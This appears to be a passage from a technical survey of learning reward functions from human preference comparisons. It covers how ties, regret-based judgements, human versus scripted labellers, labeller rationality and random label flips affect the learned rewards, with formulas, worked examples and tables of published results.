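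Read this way, a margin implies a rate of ties. A margin of 1 would mean that equally good items tie 46 per cent of the time. A margin of 3, the largest in the Llama 2 experiments, would mean about 90 per cent. (Meta's margins varied with the annotator's rating, whereas a Rao–Kupper threshold is the same for every pair, so the comparison is only loose.)

However, the shifted loss is only part of the Rao–Kupper model. Training with a fixed margin and no ties keeps the term that pushes winners ahead but omits the term that pulls tied pairs together. Suppose labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model exactly, with θ = 2 and a true Δ of 1, and compare the same two clips many times. Fitting the full model to all their answers, including ties, gives Δ = 1. Discarding the ties and using the ordinary logistic loss gives 1.31, because the remaining answers favour A by 3.71 to 1. Discarding the ties but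 keeping the margin of log 2 gives 1.80, so in this example the margin makes the overestimate worse when the ties are missing.

### What forced choices do to the scores

Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate the size of the error when labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model but have no tie option. They assume that these labellers pick either item with equal probability when they would otherwise report a tie.

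In the example, A then wins 0.576 + ½ × 0.269 = 0.710 of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits this share when σ(Δ) = 0.710, which gives Δ = log(0.710/0.290) = 0.897. The true difference was 1. For any θ and true difference Δ, the fitted difference is

Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so forced choices shrink differences without reversing them. The error is at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

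| True Δ | Fitted Δ, θ = 2 | Fitted Δ, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 2.798 | 2.147 |

Small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. With θ = 5, a true difference of 0.5 shrinks by 44 per cent and a true difference of 3 by 28 per cent. This uneven shrinkage could change an agent's choice between a safe outcome and a gamble, although the order of the individual outcomes stays the same.

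The calculation treats each pair separately, which a reward model can't do. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula with θ = 2 gives a gap of 0.897 for each of those pairs and 1.830 for A against C. The two smaller gaps add up to 1.794, so no set of scores fits all three pairs exactly.

The size of the bias depends on whether people split ties at random. In the perceptual account behind the Rao–Kupper model, a labeller in doubt still has a faint impression that one clip is better. If people without a tie option follow this impression, they choose A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Their choices then fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the bias disappears. The Llama 2 reward model predicted choices on close pairs little better than chance, which suggests that these choices are nearer to random, though a weak reward model could explain part of that result.

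The fitted Δ also depends on which tie model describes the labellers. The table gives the fitted Δ when the true Δ is 1, again with θ = 2 and ν = ½.

| How the labellers behave | Ties split at random, or half-and-half labels | Ties discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.897 | 1.311 |
| Davidson | 0.664 | 1.000 |

If labellers follow the Davidson model, discarding ties is harmless on average, because the remaining answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they follow the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties causes a larger error than splitting them. Choosing the safer treatment requires knowing how often labellers tie at different values of Δ.

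Liu and colleagues checked their result by simulation, using a known reward function and labels generated by the Rao–Kupper model. A reward model trained with ties was closer to the true differences than one trained on forced choices, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

They also propose a correction for datasets without ties. During training, the program estimates the bias from the current score difference, subtracts it, and uses the result in the ordinary logistic loss. With θ = 5, this raised the accuracy of a very small language model on held-out pairs from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. A larger model trained this way won 55.8 per cent of its comparisons with the uncorrected version according to one language-model judge, and 53.7 per cent according to another.

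These gains probably do not come from removing the bias. The correction enlarges Δ before the sigmoid, so the loss is lowest when the model's own Δ is smaller. In the example with θ = 2, the best fit would fall from 0.897 to about 0.80, further from the true value of 1. Undoing the bias would require shrinking Δ inside the loss. For small differences and θ = 5, the correction multiplies Δ by 1.8, much like a change in the temperature of the loss. This alone could have helped a model trained for a single pass through the data.

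### Tests on text

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimization (DPO), which scores a response by the change in its probability. Their three tasks were translating Chinese into English, translating French into English, and summarising online posts.

For each sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations, which were scored with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO and counted the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt as tied. They assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 1, and did not tune these values.

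Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as forced choices, with the nominally better response as the winner, made the results worse on all three tasks. With either tie model, adding the same pairs produced translations and summaries about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the language model changed less from its starting point.

The clearest effect was on the scores. The researchers measured Δ on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese–English translations kept out of training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Δ at the weakest of three settings of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

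| Training | Δ on clear pairs | Δ on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO with Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs only, the model predicted a near-certain winner for most tied pairs. Training without ties does nothing to prevent this. When the researchers used the Rao–Kupper formula to sort pairs into wins and ties, this model recognised 33 per cent of the ties, while the one trained with Rao–Kupper recognised 72 per cent. However, the Rao–Kupper model was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75 per cent compared with 87 per cent.

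Including ties made the scores more sensible, but the translations were no better than those from clear pairs alone. The tied pairs were those whose automatic scores differed least, not pairs that labellers had declared tied. Chen and colleagues note that no substantial preference dataset with ties declared by humans existed at the time.

Liu and colleagues had the same shortage of ties labelled by humans, so they asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. They then trained DPO on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The version with a tie model beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties grew, and most often when every training pair was a tie. In that extreme case ordinary DPO could learn only from arbitrary winners, so the result indicates how much damage they can do. The researchers expected almost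 no effect when ties made up 1 or 2 per cent of the data, as in the full dataset.

### Ties in robot data

Ties can be much more common than that. In *W-RIZZ*, Schreiber, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate from camera images how easily a robot could drive over each piece of ground. People compared pairs of points in the images, rather than trajectories, and said which point was easier to cross or that the two were equal. About 65 per cent of the labels in the validation set were ties, as calculated from the reported error rates. Discarding ties would have lost most of the 24,837 answers, which took about three working days to collect.

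The network gives each point a score between 0 and 1. The loss is a squared hinge for a preference and the squared difference for a tie:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − Δ)² if the first point is better

loss = Δ² if they are equal

Suppose 60 per cent of people say that the first point is better and 40 per cent say that the points are equal. The average loss is then lowest at Δ = 0.3. If 80 per cent say that the first point is better, it is lowest at Δ = 0.4, so the score difference reflects the size of the majority. Without the squares, the loss would be lowest at 0.5 whenever more than half prefer the first point and at 0 whenever fewer than half do. The size of the majority would then be lost, as it is with the plain margin ranking loss, which keeps only the direction of a preference.

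This may be why the unsquared version did worst in the experiments. The researchers counted a prediction as a tie if the scores differed by at most 0.25, and measured how often predictions differed from people's judgments.

| Loss | All pairs | Ties | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge, squared difference for ties | 12.5% | 4.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic, squared difference for ties | 15.3% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
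| Hinge, absolute difference for ties | 17.6% | 5.4% | 40.1% |

The logistic loss tended to push scores towards 0 and 1, leaving few scores in between to show degrees of difficulty. It produced less disagreement than the squared hinge (16.4 per cent against 22.5) only when Schreiber and colleagues counted score differences of up to 0.5 as ties. A small robot using the squared-hinge model crossed about 20 metres of woodland without a crash in all five attempts. But every version in the experiment had a term for ties, so the researchers did not measure what the ties contributed.

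People have also declared ties between whole robot trajectories. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) gave them an "about equal" option and modelled it with the Rao–Kupper formula. The paper is mainly about how to choose the next question. A program that selects questions only for having unpredictable answers may show two identical trajectories, since the choice between them is always uncertain. They instead selected questions by how much information the answer was expected to provide, which favours pairs that people can tell apart. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier questions and faster learning. The improvement came from the choice of questions, so it is only indirect evidence for the tie option. In tests with scripted labellers, B-Pref found that half-and-half labels helped on a hard task (covered in a later section).

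The robot reward models of 2026 handle ties differently. Krack and colleagues leave out every pair with equal rewards because, they argue, indifference is no reason to force two scores to be equal. They lose little by doing this, since their labels come from simulators and they can draw from more than 900 million pairs of steps. Leaving out ties would be riskier with rewards that only record success or failure, because most pairs would then have equal rewards, and the training data would not directly limit how differently the model scores two successes.

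*TrustRoboReward* keeps ties. A larger vision-language model scores each robot video from 1 to 5 and also labels pairs as a win, a loss or a tie. A program then changes scores that contradict the pairwise labels, treating tied videos as equivalent when ordering them. This reduces the share of contradictions in the training data from about 20 per cent to zero, but the measure only counts pairs in which the loser has the higher score, so two tied videos with scores of 1 and 5 would not count as a contradiction. Treating ties as equivalence could also cause the chain problem described earlier, but the chains are very short because each group has at most three videos.

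### Do ties carry information?

The case for discarding ties is that they don't show which clip is better. This is true of a single pair, because in both tie models a tie is as likely when Δ = 1 as when Δ = −1.

A tie gives evidence about Δ, the difference in value between the two trajectories. With θ = 2, the probability of a tie is 0.333 if Δ = 0, 0.269 if Δ = 1 and 0.066 if Δ = 3. One tie therefore hardly distinguishes Δ = 0 from Δ = 1, but it is five times as likely at Δ = 0 as at Δ = 3. Ten ties in a row on the same pair would be almost nine times as likely at Δ = 0 as at Δ = 1.

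Ties can also help a reward model rank clips that were never compared directly. Suppose annotators have preferred clip B to clip C many times, and have compared clip A only with B, calling a tie each time. A reward model trained on the ties will score A close to B and therefore above C. If we discard the ties, A has no labels left, and its score depends entirely on how the model generalises from other clips.

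A labeller's not mentioning a feature can be informative in the same way. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare two texts and name the features on which they differ. Their statistical model treats an unmentioned feature as evidence that the texts are similar in that respect. The probability that a feature goes unmentioned falls as the difference grows, along a curve of the same form as Davidson's tie probability. On 200 artificial cover letters, the complete method recovered all the features that the researchers had built in.

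Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, compared four ways of handling ties and found no advantage in modelling them explicitly. Wainer ranked machine-learning algorithms by how often each beat the others across many datasets, and counted a tie when two results differed by little more than noise. Three of the methods counted a tie as a full win for both algorithms, as half a win for each, or not at all. The fourth was Davidson's model, which gives ties their own probability. Each method predicted ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of the observed win counts. In the largest test, with 16 algorithms and 132 datasets, the ranges contained 95, 92 and 85 per cent for the first three methods, which Wainer considered equivalent, and 38 per cent for Davidson's model.

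The last figure is probably weak evidence about Davidson's model. Wainer labels the formula for a win as the probability given that there is no tie, but its denominator still includes the tie term. Firth and colleagues show that without ties the model should reduce to Bradley–Terry. If the program followed the formula as labelled, it could have predicted that two equal algorithms would each win only a third of their untied comparisons. The similar results of the other three treatments are easier to accept, because nearly all the algorithms were compared with each other on the same datasets, and ties add least when there are already plenty of wins and losses to determine the order.

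A tie carries no information about the scores if its probability doesn't depend on them, as when labellers press "equal" to work faster or because they didn't understand the clips. Labellers can also have different thresholds for ties, as Llama 3 and Qwen2 did when they gave very different numbers of ties on the same data. A single threshold θ would then treat all ties as the same evidence, although a decisive labeller's ties indicate a smaller difference in scores than a cautious labeller's.

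## What do people's comparisons actually measure?

The methods described so far for learning from clips assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger summed reward. Two clips of fast cars show why this might be wrong. In one, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum, because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward and the first car hasn't crashed yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, not just how much reward it contains.

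### Reward collected and reward lost

Suppose a delivery van earns 50 for the move that reaches its destination. Every other move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Two clips each show three moves:

- In the detour clip, the van starts on ordinary road, ten moves from its destination, and drives three moves directly away from it.
- In the direct clip, the van starts in the middle of a brick area, 13 moves from its destination. It takes the shortest way out, which is three moves on brick, and ends up ten moves away.

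The summed reward is −3 for the detour and −6 for the direct route. Under the usual preference model, a labeller would therefore choose the detour with probability σ(3), or 95 per cent.

Regret measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available:

regret = best possible return from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible return from the end)

| Clip | Summed reward | Best possible from the start | Best possible after these moves | Regret |
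|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −3 | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Direct | −6 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Each move of the detour wastes 2 points, one for the move and one for the extra distance back. The direct route wastes nothing, since the van had to cross the brick anyway. Knox and colleagues put regret into the same sigmoid as before, but the route with lower regret is more likely to be chosen. The probability that a labeller chooses the detour is σ(0 − 6), or about 0.2 per cent.

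This formula needs a correction when outcomes involve chance. If a clip shows an agent buying a lottery ticket and winning, the formula counts the win as good judgement, even if buying a ticket is a bad decision on average. The general definition of regret removes luck by comparing averages at each step. It takes the average return after the best available action and subtracts the average return after the action the agent chose, assuming the best possible behaviour from then on in both cases. Buying the ticket then has the same regret whether or not it wins.

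Answers based on regret would also be more informative. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or to lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Error-free answers based on summed reward reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is the same for both prizes. A labeller who compares regret prefers a clip of the gamble to a clip of the safe action if the prize is 11, whether the gamble wins or loses, and prefers the safe clip if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret determine which policies are best, even if the labeller never makes a mistake.

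This is a good reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Which criterion predicts people's answers?

To find out, the researchers taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards presented as dollars. The game had the road and brick costs used above, as well as coins, roadblocks and sheep. Hitting a sheep ended the game with a loss of 50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, usually three moves long. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

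They gave each preference model the true rewards, fitted only a scale factor, and measured the average loss on answers held out from the fitting. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. A loss of 0.62 is what a model would get by always giving the actual answer a probability of 54 per cent, and 0.57 corresponds to 57 per cent. Regret therefore predicted people's choices better, but neither criterion predicted them well. (Part of the remaining loss comes from people who answered "same", since a half-and-half label costs at least 0.69 under either model.)

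Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence against the usual assumption, because summed reward can't explain any pattern among such pairs.

The regret model also did better when the program had to learn the rewards from the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the data favoured the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. In these pairs, one clip reached the end of the game early, which helps to fix the additive constant that clips of equal length leave undetermined. Without the second batch, the summed-reward model led to driving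 that was worse than random.

These results come from a single small game whose rewards the participants had just learned. Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers deliberately made this difficult in most positions of the game, and regret still did better. But judging the movements of a robot with many joints could be harder.

The regret model also takes much more computation. The best possible return depends on the rewards, which change with every training update, so the program would have to solve the task again each time. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that works when rewards are weighted sums of features. The program works out in advance how much of each feature each policy in a set would accumulate. It can then quickly calculate the return of each policy under any weights, and use the highest as its estimate of the best possible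 return.

### Using regret as if it were reward

Most programs still assume that labellers compare summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked in a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), what such a program learns if the labellers actually judge by regret. A clip's regret is also a sum over its steps, so the usual training procedure can fit these answers unchanged. But it then learns the negative of each step's regret, called the optimal advantage, instead of the step's reward. In the van example, perfect training would give 0 to each move of the direct route and −2 to each move of the detour, whereas the true rewards are −2 for each direct move and −1 for each detour move.

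If the program learns these numbers exactly, using them as rewards does no harm. The best move in every position earns 0 and every other move earns less, so the agent maximises its return by always making the best move. Using these numbers as rewards is an example of the potential shaping described earlier, with Φ equal to the best possible return from each state. Learning can become easier, because each number already includes the move's long-term consequences. In simulations, agents learned faster from the fitted numbers than from the true rewards.

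However, as with the falling robot earlier, adding a constant can change whether the agent tries to end the task. If every number is 1.5 too high, a good move earns 1.5 and a bad one −0.5. The van can then earn 1.0 by driving one move away from its destination and back, so it gains more by repeating this forever than by arriving.

An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each position avoids this problem, because the constant doesn't affect which number is highest. It also needs no further reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with using the numbers as rewards, in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which approach would do better from whether the agent could earn a positive total by returning to where it started.

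One remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing, which gives the program a reference point for zero. In the experiments, this brought the highest number in each position closer to 0, but not all the way.

All the labels in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret model. The results plausibly explain why the standard method often works with human answers that don't fit its assumption. But Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the method in such cases, because it often makes agents seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

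### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways with the delivery game. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained them to work out one of the two, or changed the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by summed reward, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

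The table shows the share of answers that agreed with each criterion, with and without the researchers' influence. Each group had 39 to 43 people when the quantity was on the screen, and nine or ten when it was not.

| Method | Summed reward, control group | Summed reward, influenced | Regret, control group | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
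| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, more answers agreed with regret than with summed reward, which supports the earlier finding. Training people to use regret had no effect on their answers in a different game, perhaps because it was tiring. These participants rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained on summed reward. They may also have had less room to change, since the control group already tended to judge by regret.

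Rewording the question is the easiest method, but it had a clear effect only for summed reward. In another version of the game, with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, neither new question significantly shifted answers towards the criterion it was meant to encourage. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" unexpectedly made their answers fit regret better.

Getting people to follow a criterion more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by summed reward followed it much more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the rewards with the summed-reward model, even from answers that fit it. Training people to judge by regret improved the learned reward functions.

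These methods change people's answers to suit the model, which is hard to justify if the model leaves out something people care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods don't alter what people value, only how they turn their values into answers. But people trained on summed reward did not fully accept the rule, rating how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

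Asking people about immediate outcomes is reasonable if the program treats their answers as information only about immediate outcomes. In the delivery game, the researchers could check the result because they had set the rewards themselves. In most real tasks nobody knows the true reward, so it would be hard to tell whether training people had made their answers clearer or replaced their judgement with the designer's.

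### Human labels against scripted ones

A scripted labeller always follows summed reward, so experiments that use one can't show whether people judge differently. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a scripted labeller on three tasks for a simulated two-legged robot: standing, walking and running. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sent a crowd 200 pairs of clips per task, and 50 people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, a tie or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs for which it was "cannot tell". They used 100 pairs from each round, or 1,000 per task. The scripted labeller answered according to the simulator's reward.

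After the first round, human labels led to better behaviour on all three tasks. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as an agent trained on the simulator's reward. For the last two rows, the researchers chose the pairs on which people agreed most or least, instead of choosing pairs at random.

| Labels after one round | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
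| Human, random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Human, highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Human, lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The human and scripted labels matched on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. Running had the fewest matches but the smallest gap in performance between agents trained on the two sets of labels, so labels can disagree often and still train similar behaviour.

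Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people did better at first because they could call ties. The early clips showed mostly random movement, and the scripted labeller named a winner every time, however small the difference in reward. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by removing the ties from the human labels.

Choosing pairs with high agreement did not help on standing or walking, and the small gain on running was within the normal variation between runs. People probably agree most when the difference is obvious, so a reward model trained only on such pairs learns little about closer cases. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task.

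Over the whole training run, the scripted labels came out ahead.

| Period | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last labels | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Scripted | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

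The two sets of labels were about equally good until the last round, which came after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. From then on, the agents had to rely on what their reward models had already learned. The researchers conclude that people became less able to guide the robot as it got closer to the target behaviour.

But people also agreed more as training went on. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people had merely found the later clips harder to tell apart, their agreement should have fallen. They may instead have agreed on something other than the simulator's reward. In the standing task, for example, people might be satisfied with a posture that the simulator doesn't score highly.

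The results can't show what people's comparisons measure, because success was scored with the same reward that the scripted labeller used. A robot that people liked better could still have scored worse. The robot trained on people's labels for walking ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground, which suggests that the labels did not convey the difference between walking and running.

Scripted labels were a fair guide to human ones for much of training, but they overstated how good the final behaviour would be. The next section describes scripted labellers with errors built in to make them more realistic.

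### Measuring the rationality coefficient

Another way to deal with imperfect labellers is to measure their reliability, expressed by the rationality coefficient β. Setting β = 1, as is usual, works as long as the scale of the rewards can adjust. If the scale is fixed, or if the program combines comparisons with other kinds of feedback, β determines how much weight each answer gets.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured β by giving people a known reward function and asking them to respond as if it were their own. The score differences are then known, so the program can choose the β that makes the responses most probable. It fits β separately for comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, because some are easier to give than others.

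Overestimating β gives the labeller's mistakes too much weight. Suppose clip A is truly 1.0 better than clip B, but the labeller picks B by mistake. The program is comparing the true reward with a wrong one that puts B ahead by 1.0. With β = 1, the mistaken answer is 2.7 times as probable under the wrong reward (0.731 against 0.269). With β = 4, it is about 55 times as probable, so one mistake can outweigh a lot of other evidence.

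Underestimating β usually does less harm. If the labeller never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β is, and a low estimate only makes the program less certain than it should be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available. But a low guess can still do harm if the program also chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations. A program that assumed β = 1 for both chose the wrong kind of feedback and learned less.

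They also tested the method with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Measuring β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose between comparisons and demonstrations. The study is too small to show how reliably people compare complex robot clips. A later section covers how reliability varies between labellers.

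Adjusting β can't correct the wrong criterion either. In the van example, the detour has the larger summed reward, so the usual model gives it at least a 50 per cent chance of being chosen for every β ≥ 0. If people consistently choose the direct route, the best fit is β = 0, which treats them as answering at random. Ghosal and colleagues saw a milder version in simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when these people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes.

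### What the clip and the screen leave out

The length of a clip affects how much the choice of criterion matters. Suppose both van clips continue until the van arrives, with no further mistakes. The summed rewards are then tied at 35, but the regrets are still 6 and 0 because the detour van started in a better position. If the vans had also started in the same place, the two criteria would agree completely, as long as chance played no part. The usual assumption is therefore most likely to fail when clips are short and start in different places.

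By contrast, responses to a single text prompt share a starting point, and if the task ends with the response, there are no later effects for the comparison to leave out. The difference could reappear in longer conversations, where a response can also make the next exchange easier or harder.

Labellers have more to watch in longer clips and can miss things. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. Most cared first about safety or efficiency, but they had trouble judging either from the video. One person overlooked a slight collision between the can and the table. The videos also didn't show grip force or power use, which people said they would have taken into account.

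People's standards also changed as they learned what the robot could do. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure, then saw the robot pick one up. People apply different criteria before and after such a discovery, even if they make no mistakes. Several participants also became bored or tired.

The researchers then built an interface to help with these problems. It adds buttons that jump to important moments, such as collisions, and charts that show where a trajectory is unusual. It begins with pairs that differ clearly, so that labellers see the range of behaviour early. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair and suggests a break if the labeller's answer has changed. In a trial, 21 people used this interface and 21 used a plain one with two videos side by side. Each person compared 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats.

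| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Feeling of having missed details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but the differences in the three ratings were not. People with the plain interface contradicted themselves more often but were about as confident as the others. The gain in consistency took 39 per cent more time, which people could have used to label more pairs. Lyu and colleagues made several changes at once, so the trial doesn't show which ones helped.

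Greater consistency also doesn't prove that the answers were closer to what people wanted. The charts draw attention to whichever feature of a trajectory is most unusual, and labellers may give that feature more weight than they otherwise would. If so, the interface could make their answers more consistent partly by influencing their criteria, much as training did in the delivery game.

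## How much harm do wrong labels do, and what limits it?

Labellers who judge by the right criterion still make mistakes because they press the wrong button, miss a detail in one of the clips or lose concentration. The simplest model of these mistakes is a constant flip rate ε, which is the probability that the recorded answer is the reverse of the correct one, whatever the clips show.

### What random flips do to the scores

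Suppose that, apart from the flips, a labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model with a true score difference of Δ*. A label can favour the first clip because the labeller chose it and no flip occurred, or because the labeller chose the other clip and a flip did occur. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(label favours the first clip) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ*) + ε(1 − σ(Δ*)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ*)

This probability can never exceed 1 − ε. With many answers to the same pair, the logistic loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals this probability, so the learned difference Δ can never exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, the limit is ln 9 = 2.20. A true difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.953 = 0.862, so the model learns a difference of 1.83.

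| True Δ | Learned, ε = 0.1 | Learned, ε = 0.3 | Learned, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Wrong labels preserve the order of each pair but shrink the learned differences. Very small differences are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, and large ones shrink proportionally more because of the limit. The learned differences also no longer add up across pairs. If A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, the best fit for each of those pairs is 1.83, which implies that A leads C by about 3.7. But the best fit for direct comparisons of A with C is only 2.18.

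If a scripted labeller always picks the clip with the higher return, and a program then flips 10 per cent of the answers, the best-fitting difference in score is 2.20 for every pair, whether the returns differ by 1 or by 100. The flips stop the scores from growing without limit, but they contain no information about how far apart the returns are.

Under the margin ranking loss, the best score difference is the margin m whenever more than half of the labels favour the first clip. If ε is below one half, flips don't change which clip the majority favours, so the best difference stays at m, but the loss slopes towards it less steeply, by the same factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that the model learns the reverse order.

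### Why training does worse than this

The calculation assumes many answers to each pair, but in practice most pairs have one. If three people label a pair and each has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. With one label per pair, the error rate stays at 10 per cent, so a set of 500 comparisons contains about 50 wrong labels. A flexible network can fit many of these individually, for example by giving a high score to one particular fall.

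Wrong labels also push harder than correct ones. At Δ = 3, the push from a correct label is 0.047 and the push from a wrong one is 0.953, so one wrong label cancels about 20 correct ones. Because all clips share the network's weights, a wrong label also changes the scores of similar, unlabelled clips.

The agent then adds to the errors by searching for behaviour the model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates, and the next clips come from that behaviour. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on how far such errors can build up in *RIME*. If the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the agent's estimate of its long-run return is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. When γ is 0.99, a common value, the error can be 100 times δ.

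More labels can compensate for wrong ones, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the expected majority for the preferred trajectory in a close pair shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. Detecting that majority with the same reliability takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 6 times at 30 per cent, 25 times at 40 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent.

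### Allowing for mistakes in the loss

Christiano and colleagues built mistakes into their preference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate falls towards zero as the difference between two clips grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers completely at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to 5 per cent wrong answers:

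P(A beats B) = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05

This is the flip formula with ε = 0.05. The predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss for one label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Under this formula, a label that strongly contradicts the model is probably a mistake, so it has almost no effect on training.

Label smoothing looks similar, but it changes the label instead of the prediction, giving the recorded winner a target of 0.95 and the loser 0.05. The table shows how strongly a reversed label pushes the model under each loss when the model correctly favours the other clip by Δ.

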